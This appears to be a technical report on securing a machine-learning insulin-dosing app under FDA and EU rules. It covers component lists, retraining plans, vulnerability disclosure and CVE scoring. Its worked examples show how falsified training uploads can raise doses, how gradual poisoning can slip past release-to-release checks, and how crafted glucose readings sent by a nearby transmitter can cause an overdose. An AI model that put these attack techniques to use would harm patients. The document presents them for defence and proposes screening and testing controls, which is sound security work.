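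A longer SBOM can be less accurate. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) compared the output of four SBOM tools with hand-compiled lists. For Python and Java, GitHub's tool reported more components than Microsoft's, but Microsoft's was more accurate. Attackers may also be able to exploit weaknesses in such tools. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a literature review, describes research on manipulating an SBOM's contents by confusing a tool's file parser.

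For SBOMs that come straight from a tool, these results don't support CISA's claim that data quality has improved so much since 2021 that recipients can expect SBOMs to be accurate. A device maker should be able to do better than the tools did on public projects, because it controls its own build and can check the SBOM against it. The example maker should run at least two tools and investigate every difference.

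Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) provide the largest body of evidence on AI component lists in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*. They used an OWASP tool to generate lists in CycloneDX format for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The average completeness score was 54.31 out of 100, and no model scored above 68.7.

| Information | Share of lists that contain it |
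|---|---|
| Name and version | 100% |
| License | 73.14% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Hyperparameters | 25.40% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Meaningful description | 0.22% |
| Information about training | 0% |

Nearly every list had something in the description field, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text. A regulator that checked only whether the field was empty would have passed almost all of the lists.

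The zero for training information needs more caution, because the tool probably doesn't fill that field. It is unlikely that none of nearly 98,000 publishers wrote anything about training, and ten other fields were also empty in every list. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction methods may have affected the results. About 84% of the models generate text, so the figures are weak evidence about private medical models. They are most relevant to a device maker that wants to build on a public model, and such a maker will often have to ask the publisher what data the model was trained on.

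Erfan and colleagues also describe AIBoMGen, a tool that creates a signed list during training and records the datasets, software environment and hashes. Recording this information during training suits the example maker better than reconstructing it afterwards, because the maker controls the training server and repeats the process every quarter.

### A base model that loses support

The FDA recommends that makers plan how to update or replace third-party components when support ends. Such a plan would apply if, for example, the supplier stopped supporting the base model in 2027 but the insulin app had to remain in use until 2031. For components whose source code the maker doesn't control, the FDA suggests source code escrow, in which an independent party holds a copy.

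Putting the source code in escrow wouldn't be enough for a neural network, because nobody could recreate the weights from the code alone. The maker would also need the base weights, the training settings and access to the original data. A copy of the weights would let the maker keep using and retraining the network after the supplier left, but the maker would struggle to investigate a backdoor or bias from the supplier's training without the original data.

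The official definitions also make it easy to leave out the base model. In CISA's list, a dependency is a component that another component needs to operate. Once the maker has retrained the network, the app can run without the original file, so the base model arguably isn't a dependency. CISA also asks for only one producer per component, which would be the maker in the example. The G7 list handles this better because it covers components that derive from others and allows several producers for a model.

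### Patient data that the maker can't publish

A dataset entry can give the number of patients, the dates, the collection method and a hash of the complete dataset without including any patient records. CISA asks authors to distinguish information they don't have from information they are withholding, and to give recipients a way to ask about withheld security-related information. A hospital would then know that the example maker can trace its training data even if it won't share the details.

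Hashes of individual records would make membership inference easy, because anyone with a copy of a record could hash it and look for a match. A keyed hash prevents this because the calculation also needs a secret number that only the maker holds.

If a patient withdraws consent and the maker erases their records, the maker can no longer recompute the hash of the old dataset. It should therefore keep the original hash and note when and why the dataset changed.

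### Weights that differ on every phone

CISA recommends a new software bill of materials (SBOM) for every version or update. If 10,000 phones each adjusted their own parameters once a night, that would mean 3.65 million SBOMs a year. CISA describes a similar problem with cloud software, where frequent changes could overwhelm both the company that issues SBOMs and the recipient. It suggests that recipients could instead request snapshots through an automated interface.

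When a model adapts on the device, one SBOM per release could list the starting weights, the version of the code that adjusts them and the range allowed for each parameter. The phone would keep dated copies of its parameters so that an investigator could see which values produced a particular dose. Outsiders wouldn't have a single hash to check, but they could verify the starting weights and the code.

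### The case against longer lists

The extra work for makers is a serious objection. A maker that follows the G7 list has to maintain 50 more elements, some of them separately for each model and dataset, and update them every quarter. The FDA has dropped a longer list before. Its 2018 draft guidance called for a "cybersecurity bill of materials" that included hardware, but companies complained that this was too burdensome, and the agency replaced it with an SBOM in 2022 (Al-Faruque, 2023, *FDA premarket cybersecurity guidance clarifies SBOM requirements*).

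Makers also worry about trade secrets. The network's design, training settings and data sources may be the most valuable things a small company owns. Publishing the name of a public base model could also help attackers, who could practice on it before attacking the app. These are good reasons to limit who sees the full list, but weaker reasons to withhold it from a regulator or to not keep one at all.

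An ordinary software bill of materials (SBOM) is useful because its identifiers match entries in public vulnerability databases, so a program can warn the manufacturer when someone reports a flaw. No comparable database covers model weights or datasets, so a hospital that received the hash of a manufacturer's training data would have nothing to compare it with. The G7 working group warns that an AI SBOM isn't sufficient unless organizations connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

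But the maker can use the extra fields without a public database. With the duplicate sensor readings, it already knows which records are bad and only needs to find the releases that used them. To find them, it should keep the full list of datasets, base models and training runs internally, and include the relevant parts in its submissions. Hospitals and patients could receive a shorter SBOM that lists the libraries and the version and hash of the weights, which is enough to check which model a phone is running.

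## Planning for retraining and on-device adaptation

A component list and a valid signature identify the file on a patient's phone, but a reviewer can't tell from them why the model in it behaves as it does. This gap is small for ordinary firmware, because the reviewer can read the code that engineers wrote to define its behavior. The insulin app's model learns its behavior from patients' records, and that behavior changes with every quarterly release.

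### What fixed, signed firmware assures

Consider a conventional insulin pump running firmware version 3.2. If the maker protects its signing key and the pump checks signatures, everyone involved can rely on four things:

- **The reviewed version is the one running.** The pump rejects unsigned files, and an inspector can compare the hash of its firmware with the hash in the maker's records.
- **The maker can rebuild the file from source.** The same source code and the same tools should produce the same file, so a mismatch would expose tampering after the engineers finished the code.
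- **Tests on one unit hold for every unit of that version.** If version 3.2 stops insulin correctly on the test bench, the same code will do so in 50,000 pumps, apart from hardware faults.
- **The maker can restore an earlier version.** If version 3.2 has a serious bug, the maker still has version 3.1 and knows how it behaved.

Makers have to work for these assurances even with firmware. For example, some build tools write the current date into the file, so two builds of the same code will differ unless the engineers prevent it. The FDA recommends that makers preserve complete build environments, test suites and debugging tools so that they can patch a product safely later. It doesn't mention training records, which the maker of a learned controller would need for the same purpose.

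### Which assurances survive a changing model

| Assurance | Locked model | Batch retraining | On-device adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed version is running | Holds | **Weakened:** the maker approved this file, but the regulator saw older weights | **Fails** after the first adjustment |
| Maker can rebuild the file | Holds if the maker kept the records, code and settings | Same condition, for every release | **Fails** unless the phone logs every input and adjustment |
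| One test covers all units | Holds | Holds within a release, then **lapses** | **Fails:** each phone has its own parameters |
| Maker can restore an earlier version | Holds | Holds for the file, but false records may remain in the training set | **Weakened:** an older copy may already contain the fault |

Rebuilding a model is harder than the table suggests. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the records in random order, so the maker has to save the random seeds as well as the data. Graphics processors can also add numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding, and these tiny differences can grow during training. Two runs on identical records may therefore produce different files that behave almost alike. The maker can force a fixed order, which usually slows training, or compare the two models' doses in the same test situations. Even an exact match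 shows only that the weights came from those records, not that the records were true.

Restoring an old firmware version also restores its security flaws. The example app avoids this because it stores its weights in a separate file, so the maker can return to July's weights and keep October's security fixes in the code. But if false records caused the problem, January's retraining will bring it back unless the maker finds and removes those records.

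With on-device adaptation, the phone can keep dated copies of the controller's parameters, but someone must still work out when the fault began. The patient's body may have changed since then, so restoring a copy from three months ago could undo an adjustment the patient needs.

### One false record among eleven

A very small model is enough to show how a correctly signed update can be harmful. Suppose a controller has one weight, $k$, and calculates the dose as $d = kx$, where $x$ is how far glucose is above the target. The maker fits $k$ by least squares, with a line that has to pass through the origin:

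$$k = \frac{\sum x_i d_i}{\sum x_i^2}$$

Ten honest records each describe a patient who was 100 mg/dL above target and needed 2 units:

$$k = \frac{10 \times 100 \times 2}{10 \times 100^2} = \frac{2{,}000}{100{,}000} = 0.020$$

Someone then uploads one false record of a patient who was 200 mg/dL above target and needed 12 units:

$$k = \frac{2{,}000 + 200 \times 12}{100{,}000 + 200^2} = \frac{4{,}400}{140{,}000} = 0.0314$$

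For a patient 100 mg/dL above target, the dose rises 57%, from 2 units to 3.14. The false record makes up 9% of the data but has 29% of the influence, because this method weights each record by the square of $x$.

The usual security checks find nothing wrong. The record arrived from a valid account over an encrypted connection, the maker signed the new weights with the right key, and the software list contains the same components as before. The FDA acknowledges that authentication doesn't verify that data are valid. The range checks the FDA recommends probably wouldn't help, since some real patients reach 200 mg/dL above target and some need 12 units.

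More data would dilute the false record. With 10,000 honest records, the false record would raise the dose only from 2 units to 2.0016, and the attacker would need 1,000 such records to reach 3.14. Dilution protects a neural network less. The small model uses the same single weight in every situation, so all the honest records counteract the false ones. A network can learn a separate response to a rare situation, such as high glucose at night after heavy exercise, where an attacker may have to outnumber only a few honest records. The published glucose experiments altered readings during use, so they don't show how many false training records an attacker would need.

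Screening works better when it compares records with each other. In the small model, $k$ is a weighted average of the ratios $d_i/x_i$, which are 0.02 for the honest records and 0.06 for the false one. If the maker rejects any record whose ratio is more than 25% above 0.02, $k$ cannot exceed 0.025, however many records are accepted.

That ceiling moves if the maker measures the 25% from the latest release. An attacker could then gradually raise $k$ to 0.025 in the first quarter, 0.031 in the second and 0.049 by the end of the year, nearly two and a half times the original value. The maker should therefore measure from the model that the regulator reviewed. Strict screening can also exclude valid records, because some people with insulin resistance need three times the usual dose. A model trained without those records will dose them badly.

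### The FDA's passage on algorithm changes

Retrained models may qualify for the reduced documentation that the FDA accepts for changes unlikely to affect cybersecurity. The agency's February 2026 guidance lists three examples of such changes, which are new materials, a different sterilization method and "a change to an algorithm without change to architecture/software structure/connectivity".

October's retraining fits the last example because it leaves the network's layers, the app's code and the phone's connections unchanged. If the maker had to file for the new weights, it could refer to its earlier vulnerability plan, summarize any changes to it and supply an SBOM. Two statements could replace the full security documentation. One would say whether the device currently has critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risk, and the other whether the maker has fixed any vulnerabilities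 with uncontrolled risk since the last authorization. If false records had raised everyone's dose without the maker noticing, it could honestly answer no to both.

The passage makes sense for conventional software. When a company's own engineers rewrite a dosing formula, outsiders have no influence on the result, and new penetration tests would probably find nothing. Fitting the formula to uploaded records gives outsiders some influence over it, even though the software's structure stays the same.

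The FDA has a partial answer to this objection. It intends to consider "known cybersecurity concerns" that apply to the device, whatever the type of change. Data poisoning is arguably a known concern for any model that learns from uploads, since the agency described it in its 2025 draft on AI. A reviewer could therefore ask how the maker screened the new records. But the maker doesn't have to volunteer that information, and nobody can raise a concern about a particular batch of false records until someone notices it.

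The gap is also smaller when a company first retrains a device whose model had been locked. The FDA lists new connectivity and changes to the update process among the changes that may affect cybersecurity, and a new route from patients' phones to a training server could count as either. The problem arises in later rounds of retraining, when the route already exists and only the records are new.

The FDA could fix this by limiting the example to algorithm changes that don't depend on data from outside the company. In the meantime, the example maker should include a short account of where the new records came from, how it screened them and how the new doses differ from those of the authorized model.

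### How a PCCP works

A maker with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) may not have to file a new submission for the new weights. Congress put these optional plans into law in the same legislation as section 524B. The maker submits the plan with its 510(k), De Novo request or PMA, and the FDA reviews it along with the device. Later changes that follow the authorized plan need no new submission.

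The current guidance for AI devices is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August of that year. It recommends three parts:

- **The description of modifications** lists what will change. "Improve the model" would be too vague. The insulin app's plan could cover new weights for the same network, with the same inputs and outputs and for the same patients.
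- **The modification protocol** sets out how the maker will make and test each change. It covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance.
- **The impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

The August 2025 version replaced the first final version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a law firm summary by Brown and Szewczyk (2025), describes the same three parts and six worked examples in the August version.

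The worked example closest to a learned controller is software that recommends ventilator settings, which a healthcare provider then enters. The maker plans to retrain the model for patients with a particular condition. In one scenario, it follows the protocol and releases the new model without a submission. In another, it has to use a different reference standard (the measure of the right answer) from the one in the protocol, so it needs a new submission even though the plan listed the retraining.

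According to the FDA, deviating from an authorized plan would generally make the device adulterated and misbranded, and the agency could respond with a seizure or an injunction. So if a new model fails its acceptance criteria for a reason the maker can't resolve, the maker should record the failure and not release the model.

A PCCP may be hard to get for a device that doses insulin. At a January 2025 webinar, someone from an ethics review board asked whether tests under a plan would need an investigational device exemption, the permission required for some clinical trials. Aneesh Deoras of the FDA replied that it depends on the device, but that a change needing an exemption would probably be too significant for a PCCP, according to the transcript, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025). The example maker would therefore have to persuade the FDA that recorded data and simulations are enough to judge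 each new set of weights. Its case would be strongest if the plan allowed only small departures from the model the FDA had already reviewed.

### What the guidance covers on security

The PCCP guidance deals with poisoning more directly than the cybersecurity guidance does. In an appendix to the 2024 version, the FDA asks what controls prevent and identify unauthorized manipulation of the training, tuning and test data, such as maliciously adding or deleting records to change the model's performance. The agency also asks how the maker would trace data problems and whether it has criteria for returning devices to a previous version.

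These are questions for the maker to consider, with no minimum standard for the answers. For the security of the update itself, the FDA refers makers to the two parts of its cybersecurity guidance that cover management plans and software updates. Neither part mentions training data in the 2026 edition. Brown and Szewczyk report that the August 2025 version still calls for update procedures to include cybersecurity validation, monitoring in real use and plans for undoing an update.

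A maker that asks for permission to retrain repeatedly can expect questions about false records. One that files a separate 510(k) for each retrained model can cite the passage on algorithm changes and submit much less, even though the two makers' training servers may be equally exposed.

### Automatic and patient-specific changes

In a PCCP, the maker must state who or what makes each change and which devices receive it. A change is manual if a person reviews or decides on it, and automatic if software carries it out alone. It is global if every device gets the same update, and local if the update differs by clinic or patient. The example maker's quarterly release is manual and global. An app that adjusted its own parameters every night would make automatic, local changes.

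The FDA is willing to consider plans for automatic changes but notes that they add complexity. It suggests that makers set limits ("guardrails") on what the software may change. It wants plans for local changes to describe the conditions that justify treating one site or patient differently. At the webinar, Nicholas Petrick of the FDA confirmed that the guidance applies to continuously learning devices and strongly encouraged makers to discuss such plans with the agency before filing.

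None of this is a ban, but a maker can't tell in advance how wide the boundaries may be. If a controller could cause an overdose, it would be unwise to build the product before discussing those boundaries.

### How many devices have a PCCP

The number of authorized PCCPs is hard to establish. By December 2024 the FDA had reviewed enough of them to note that most were for machine learning devices. In 2025 a panel at the Food and Drug Law Institute's annual conference discussed trends among devices with PCCPs and the plans' spread to other countries, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the AI Trends in Medical Devices Panel* (2025). A careful count could start from the FDA's letters of authorization, which give the title and version number of each device's plan.

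Even an exact count of plans would reveal little about learned controllers, because a plan can cover a change as small as supporting more smartphones, as in the FDA's example of an app that analyzes skin lesions. A count of the plans that let a maker retrain a model that controls a therapy would be more useful.

### A draft security section for the insulin app

The draft below covers one planned change, the quarterly replacement of the weights. The inputs, layers, outputs, runtime limits and app code stay the same. The thresholds are illustrative, and a manufacturer would have to justify its own.

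1. **Collection.** The server accepts records only from logged-in accounts with paired devices. It stores each record with its account, app version, sensor model and arrival time, in a log that staff can add to but can't edit.
2. **Screening.** The maker compares each reported dose with the pump's delivery record and sets aside any mismatch. A clinician examines records that imply a need more than 25% above the originally authorized model's dose. No account supplies more than 0.1% of the records, and new accounts wait one quarter before their records count.
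3. **Record of the training run.** Before training, the maker signs a file containing the hash of the dataset, the code version, the settings and the random seeds.
4. **Testing.** The maker tests the new weights on records from clinical sites that never passed through the app's upload route. In 500 fixed situations, no dose may exceed the originally authorized model's dose by more than 10%. The maker also repeats its tests with altered readings and reports the result for the worst-affected patient.
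5. **Release.** Two employees with separate keys sign the weights. The new file goes to 1% of users for a week, then to 10% for another week, then to everyone.
6. **Going back.** If time below 70 mg/dL rises by a fifth among early users compared with other users, or the runtime limits trim twice as many doses, the maker returns the early users to the previous weights within 24 hours. It keeps that quarter's records out of training until it finds the cause.
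7. **Limits of the plan.** New inputs, different layers, looser runtime limits or a new source of training records fall outside the plan, and the maker assesses whether they need a new submission.

The poisoned model from the small example would fail the fourth step, because its dose was 57% too high. Comparing each release only with the one before would be a much weaker check, because four increases of 10% in a year compound to 46%. The FDA recommends comparing a modified model with both the original and the most recent version, which would detect slow drift as well as a sudden jump.

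The FDA wants makers to keep test data separate from development data and generally to collect it at different sites. Its main concern is overfitting and bias, but the separation also keeps an attacker who poisons a model with falsified uploads from making that model look accurate in testing.

The gradual release can detect only common problems. If the app has 10,000 users, the first group has 100. If a severe overdose normally happens once in 1,000 patient-weeks, the maker would expect 0.1 cases in that group in the first week, or 0.3 if the new model tripled the risk. Most likely, it would see none either way. The draft therefore relies on time with low glucose and on trimmed doses, which produce data from every patient every day.

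An overly precise plan could be hard to change later. If attackers learned to stay just under the 25% threshold, the maker would want to lower it, but the FDA believes that changes to an authorized plan will generally need a new submission. A special 510(k), a shorter procedure for changes to a company's own device, may be suitable in some cases. The maker would do better to write the controls as minimums from the start and to ask the FDA before filing whether the maker may tighten them on its own. Urgent security fixes need a separate route.

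The maker also has to decide whether patients may refuse an update, which is one of the questions in the FDA's appendix. Someone whose glucose is well controlled has good reason to keep the old weights. But each refusal leaves another version in use, which the maker must monitor and may have to repair. Letting patients postpone a release for a few weeks would be a reasonable compromise. The label should tell them that the app has a PCCP, and release notes should explain what changed and how well the new version performs.

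### Planned changes under EU law

Similarly, the EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a maker substantially modifies a high-risk system. Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change after sale that the maker didn't foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

Article 43 adds that, for systems that continue to learn after sale, changes the maker determined in advance and described in the technical documentation for the initial assessment are not substantial modifications. It is debatable whether an app with locked weights "continues to learn" because its maker retrains it every quarter. The maker may not need to settle this, since the general definition of a substantial modification already excludes changes planned in the initial assessment.

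The MDR separately requires the notified body to approve changes to an approved class III device that could affect its safety and performance or its conditions of use. New weights for an insulin controller could clearly do so. The MDR doesn't define an equivalent of the PCCP, so a change that the AI Act treats as planned may still need the notified body's approval.

| | US: PCCP | EU: AI Act, from August 2028 | EU: MDR |
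|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the planned change | FDA | Notified body | Notified body |
| Effect of planning it in advance | No new submission | Not a substantial modification | None defined in the regulation |
| How security enters | Questions on data controls, updates and going back | Article 15 is one of the requirements a change may affect | Through safety and performance |

For security, the AI Act has a better test than the FDA's passage on algorithm changes. The Act's test is whether an unplanned change affects compliance, including with the measures against data poisoning in Article 15, regardless of whether the software's structure stayed the same. Neither set of rules provides a way to detect a poisoned release that the maker believes is sound, so both depend on the quality of the maker's screening and tests.

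The example maker could write one plan for both markets. It should ask its notified body early whether the body will review the retraining procedure once and then check only a summary of each release. If the body insists on approving every set of weights, quarterly retraining may not be practical in the EU, and the maker might release only once a year. Yearly releases would create fewer opportunities for a poisoned update, but patients would wait longer for improvements.

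### Authorized devices that already adapt to the patient

Regulators have accepted limited forms of on-device adaptation for years. Some pacemakers measure how strong a pulse the heart muscle needs and adjust their output to save the battery. The Omnipod 5 insulin system updates its estimate of the patient's daily insulin needs each time the patient changes the pump, about every three days.

When the FDA cleared the iLet insulin pump in May 2023, it noted that the system needs only the patient's body weight to start. The controller then adjusts its dosing based on the patient's glucose readings and earlier doses. Instead of counting carbohydrates, patients tell the system whether a meal is usual, larger or smaller for them. Two people with the same glucose reading can therefore get different doses from the same software, and nobody at the company has approved either person's dosing parameters.

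d-Nav adapts more cautiously. It revises its recommended doses for people with type 2 diabetes as new readings come in. The patient still injects each dose, which leaves a chance to notice that something is wrong, although many patients will simply follow the device.

These devices show that the FDA doesn't require identical parameters in every unit. Manufacturers can instead provide evidence for the rule that adjusts the parameters. In the iLet's main trial, the controller adapted to each participant over 13 weeks, so the trial tested the adaptation along with the dosing. Such a device can reach the market without a PCCP for its daily adjustments because the FDA clears the adjustment rule as part of the device, and that rule stays fixed.

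The precedent is weaker evidence about security. The FDA cleared d-Nav before section 524B existed, and the iLet's makers filed before the section took effect in March 2023. DBLG2 is more relevant because the FDA cleared it, with its self-learning module, in 2025. But a clearance doesn't show that anyone tested how the module responds to false readings over several days.

Adaptation can make the effects of an attack last longer. Suppose an app starts with $k = 0.020$ and moves it each night by 10% of the distance to that day's estimate. An attacker falsifies the readings so that the estimate is 0.060:

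$$k_1 = 0.020 + 0.1 \times (0.060 - 0.020) = 0.024$$

After a second day, $k$ would reach 0.0276. For a patient 100 mg/dL above target, the dose would rise from 2 units to 2.76. If the app caps $k$ at 25% above its starting value, the dose stops at 2.5 units. But after the attack ends, the error shrinks by only 10% a day, so it takes about a week to halve. A controller with fixed parameters would recover as soon as it received correct readings. The app should therefore let the patient or clinic restore the starting values immediately.

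With limits like this, the maker can test the range that all phones must stay within instead of testing the parameters on each phone. This replaces the lost assurance that one test covers every unit. For one parameter, the maker tests both limits and some points between them. Five parameters have 32 combinations of lower and upper limits, which a simulator can run overnight. A network with 10,000 adjustable weights has $2^{10{,}000}$ combinations, too many for any test program to cover, and small changes in many weights can add up to a large change in dose.

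The authorized insulin devices support limited adaptation in the example app, but offer little support for retraining all of a neural network's weights on the phone. The maker could lock the weights between quarterly releases and let the phone adjust a few parameters, such as the patient's sensitivity to insulin, within a range the clinic has approved. The phone would log each adjustment, and the runtime limits would stay outside the part that adapts.

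## Handling vulnerability reports and patching a model

Suppose a security researcher writes to the maker of the insulin app in early November, a month after the October weights went out. The researcher copied the weights from a phone and searched for glucose readings that cause the network to propose the wrong dose. Six readings that alternate between about 165 and 150 mg/dL over half an hour, ending at 150, cause it to propose 2.2 units of insulin. If one unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL and the target is 110, the patient needs only 0.8 units. The larger dose would lower glucose to 40 mg/dL, which is low enough to cause a seizure, and the app's runtime limit of 2.5 units would not block it. The researcher also built a transmitter that can send these readings to another patient's phone if the transmitter is nearby while that patient pairs a new sensor.

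### A vulnerability, a performance defect or both

The maker can confirm the basic finding in minutes because a locked model gives the same dose whenever it receives the same inputs. Working out how much the finding matters takes longer. Cattell and Ghosh (2024), who want to adapt coordinated disclosure to machine learning, point out that a reported problem in a model has to meet a threshold of statistical validity. For the insulin app, the maker needs to know how far the readings can vary before the overdose disappears and how often the pattern occurs without an attacker.

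Suppose the maker searches the records from October, when 10,000 people used the new weights for 30 days. In those 300,000 patient-days, the pattern occurred six times, apparently because of noisy sensors. All six patients noticed their glucose falling and ate something. The natural rate is therefore about one overdose per 50,000 patient-days, or one every five days among all users.

The flaw is a performance defect because it occurs in ordinary use, but it is also a vulnerability. *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016), the FDA's guidance on devices already on the market, defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a threat could exploit, and the researcher's transmitter shows how someone could exploit this one. The FDA adds that an exploit can be accidental, but it defines a threat as something that acts through unauthorized access, altered information or a similar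 route. A noisy sensor fits that definition poorly, so without the transmitter the maker could reasonably have treated the flaw as only a defect.

| | As a performance defect | As a vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | How often does it happen? | How easily could someone cause it? |
| Can the maker leave it because it is rare? | Sometimes | Not if an attacker can reproduce it |
| Section 524B patch duties | Do not apply | Apply |
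| Who hears about it | Users, and regulators if it is reportable | The same, plus the researcher and security organizations |

In its 2026 guidance, the FDA accepts that a company may leave an ordinary defect unfixed if the effect is small or unlikely, but warns that an exploitable defect may need fixing because it could lead to greater and different harm. A company that treats a vulnerability report as a rare glitch could therefore wrongly leave the defect unfixed.

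The accidental overdoses matter just as much when the flaw is called a vulnerability. *Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump Recall* (Ticong, 2026) reports 1,248 serious injuries linked to a malfunction in one pump. If the manufacturer in the example fixed only the pairing process, it would stop the transmitter but not the accidental overdoses.

### Working with the researcher

Coordinated disclosure starts when the maker confirms receipt to the person who reported the flaw, which the FDA recommends doing within a specified time. The FDA also recognizes two international standards for the process, ISO/IEC 29147 on disclosing vulnerabilities and ISO/IEC 30111 on handling them inside the company. The maker and the researcher then agree on what to publish and when. If they can't agree, or the flaw affects several companies, a coordinator such as CISA or the CERT Coordination Center can mediate. In this case,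 the sensor company should join early because the pairing process involves its product.

CERT/CC normally publishes a vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists, though it makes exceptions. Training and testing a new model could easily take longer. The maker should ask early for more time if it needs it, and explain what it is doing to protect patients in the meantime.

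An advisory for the app should name the affected weights as well as the app version, because two phones with the same app code may be running different models. It doesn't need to include the six readings, but leaving them out gives limited protection because anyone with the app can run the same search on the same weights. Geller (2026), in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*, describes how much cheaper such searches have become for connected devices. Participants at a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026) reported that AI was increasing the number of reports and the work of checking and fixing them. The example maker could receive dozens of similar patterns after every release and would need an automated way to replay them and group those with the same cause.

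The FDA also expects the disclosure plan to cover flaws that the maker finds itself. If the maker's own testers had discovered the pattern, the maker would still have to decide whether and how to tell patients.

### Controlled or uncontrolled risk

The 2016 guidance recommends that the maker rate how exploitable the flaw is and how badly it could hurt a patient. For harm, the FDA suggests a scale from negligible (temporary discomfort) to catastrophic (death). The maker then combines the ratings to decide whether the risk is controlled (acceptable) or uncontrolled (unacceptable). The FDA wants a yes-or-no decision even when a case is unclear.

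In a similar worked example from the agency, a researcher tells a company that an unauthorized person can reprogram its pacemaker or defibrillator because of a fixed password. Nobody is known to have used the flaw, and it is only moderately exploitable, but it could lead to permanent impairment or death, so the risk counts as uncontrolled. The company sends out a tested emergency patch within 60 days.

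The overdose pattern belongs in the same category. An attacker has to be nearby at the right moment, which lowers exploitability, but the harm could be fatal, and the natural overdoses show that the app's existing limits don't prevent them. If the researcher had found only a way to read someone's glucose values, the risk would be controlled, because the FDA doesn't count a loss of privacy as patient harm.

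### Reporting deadlines in the US and the EU

For an uncontrolled risk, US makers must normally report the correction to the FDA under a regulation called Part 806. In the 2016 guidance, the FDA says it does not intend to enforce this if the maker meets four conditions:

- The maker knows of no deaths or serious adverse events linked to the vulnerability.
- Within 30 days of learning of the vulnerability, it tells users, identifies interim protections and has a plan for the fix.
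- Within 60 days, it distributes a tested fix that makes the remaining risk acceptable.
- It actively participates in an information sharing and analysis organization (ISAO), a group in which companies exchange information about threats.

A maker must therefore meet the 30-day and 60-day deadlines to avoid having to file a report. Both deadlines still applied in late 2026. In its February 2026 guidance, the FDA refers to the 2016 document as current and uses it to define both kinds of risk. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) describes the newer guidance as a supplement to the 2016 document. Some of the 2016 document's references are out of date because the FDA's revised quality system regulation took effect on February 2, 2026.

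Part 803, which covers deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions, has no such exception. The six natural overdoses caused no serious injuries, but a malfunction is reportable if it would probably cause one if it recurred. The example maker should therefore file a report, however quickly it fixes the model. The FDA's 2025 draft on AI doesn't help with borderline cases, because the agency expressly excluded both kinds of report from the draft's scope.

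Under the EU's MDR, a malfunction is a serious incident if it might have led to death or a serious decline in health, so the six near misses probably qualify. The researcher's demonstration alone would be harder to classify. A manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident is reportable must still report it within the deadline.

| Rule | The clock starts when the maker | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
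| US, Part 803 | learns of a reportable injury, death or malfunction | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed to prevent substantial harm to the public |
| US, Part 806 | begins a correction or removal to reduce a health risk | 10 working days |
| FDA guidance of 2016 | learns of a vulnerability with uncontrolled risk | 30 days to inform users, 60 days to distribute a fix |
| EU, MDR | learns of a serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health; 2 for a serious public health threat |
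| EU, NIS2 | learns of a significant incident in its own systems | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a notification, one month for a final report |

NIS2 would matter only if someone had broken into the maker's servers, for example to plant the records that caused the flaw. Under the MDR, the maker must also tell the authorities before starting a safety correction, unless the correction is too urgent to wait. A company selling in both markets will usually reach the EU's 15-day deadline first, so it should start the medical assessment while its engineers are still replaying the pattern.

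### CVE identifiers for a flaw in a model

A CVE identifier is a public number for one vulnerability, which companies, hospitals and scanning tools can all use to refer to the same flaw. The system developed around software products with version numbers. In a thought experiment at the CERT Coordination Center, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2021) asked what would change if flaws in learning algorithms and in individual trained models received identifiers too. A weakness in a training method could affect hundreds of products, whereas the researcher's six readings may affect only the October weights.

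The chipmaker NVIDIA argues that models should almost never receive vulnerability identifiers. It would first ask whether the model has failed at its intended task in a way that violates a security property, and then whether the problem is specific enough to that model that an identifier would help users find and fix it. Any model that people can query freely is open to misleading inputs, so an identifier for each case would only restate a known class of attack. On this view, the vulnerability in the insulin app is the weak pairing process, and the network's response is ordinary model behavior in an unsafe setting.

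This argument works well for general-purpose models, which have countless misleading inputs and no single correct output, but less well for a model with one job. The insulin network failed at its intended task, and a public record could show users exactly which versions of the weights are affected and which are safe. The maker could reasonably request one identifier for the pairing flaw and another for the October weights, since the two need different fixes.

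The CVE Program recommends assigning an identifier to any public disclosure that meets its criteria, regardless of the flaw's severity, and describing in the record the conditions an attack needs. For the app, those would include the transmitter's range and the moment of pairing. The program published advice on AI-related flaws in February 2025, but practice is still developing. MITRE, the nonprofit that maintains a related catalog of software weakness types, expects to update the catalog's AI category frequently. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) describes a system of AI agents built to sort records from 2021 to 2025 into ordinary flaws, flaws in the AI supply chain and attacks on models. The need for such a tool suggests that a hospital couldn't easily search the records for flaws in models.

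### Why the severity score looks too low

CVE records often include a CVSS score, which adds an impact rating to the exploitability rating. Suppose an analyst rates the attack as nearby, complex and dependent on the patient pairing a sensor, but possible without an account. The attack alters data, which has an impact value of 0.56, and neither reveals data nor shuts the app down. In version 3.1, the score is

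$$6.42 \times 0.56 + 8.22 \times 0.62 \times 0.44 \times 0.85 \times 0.62 \approx 4.8$$

CVSS rates a score of 4.8 out of 10 as "medium". The score would be the same if the attack revealed the patient's glucose history instead of changing the dose, because CVSS gives confidentiality and integrity equal weight.

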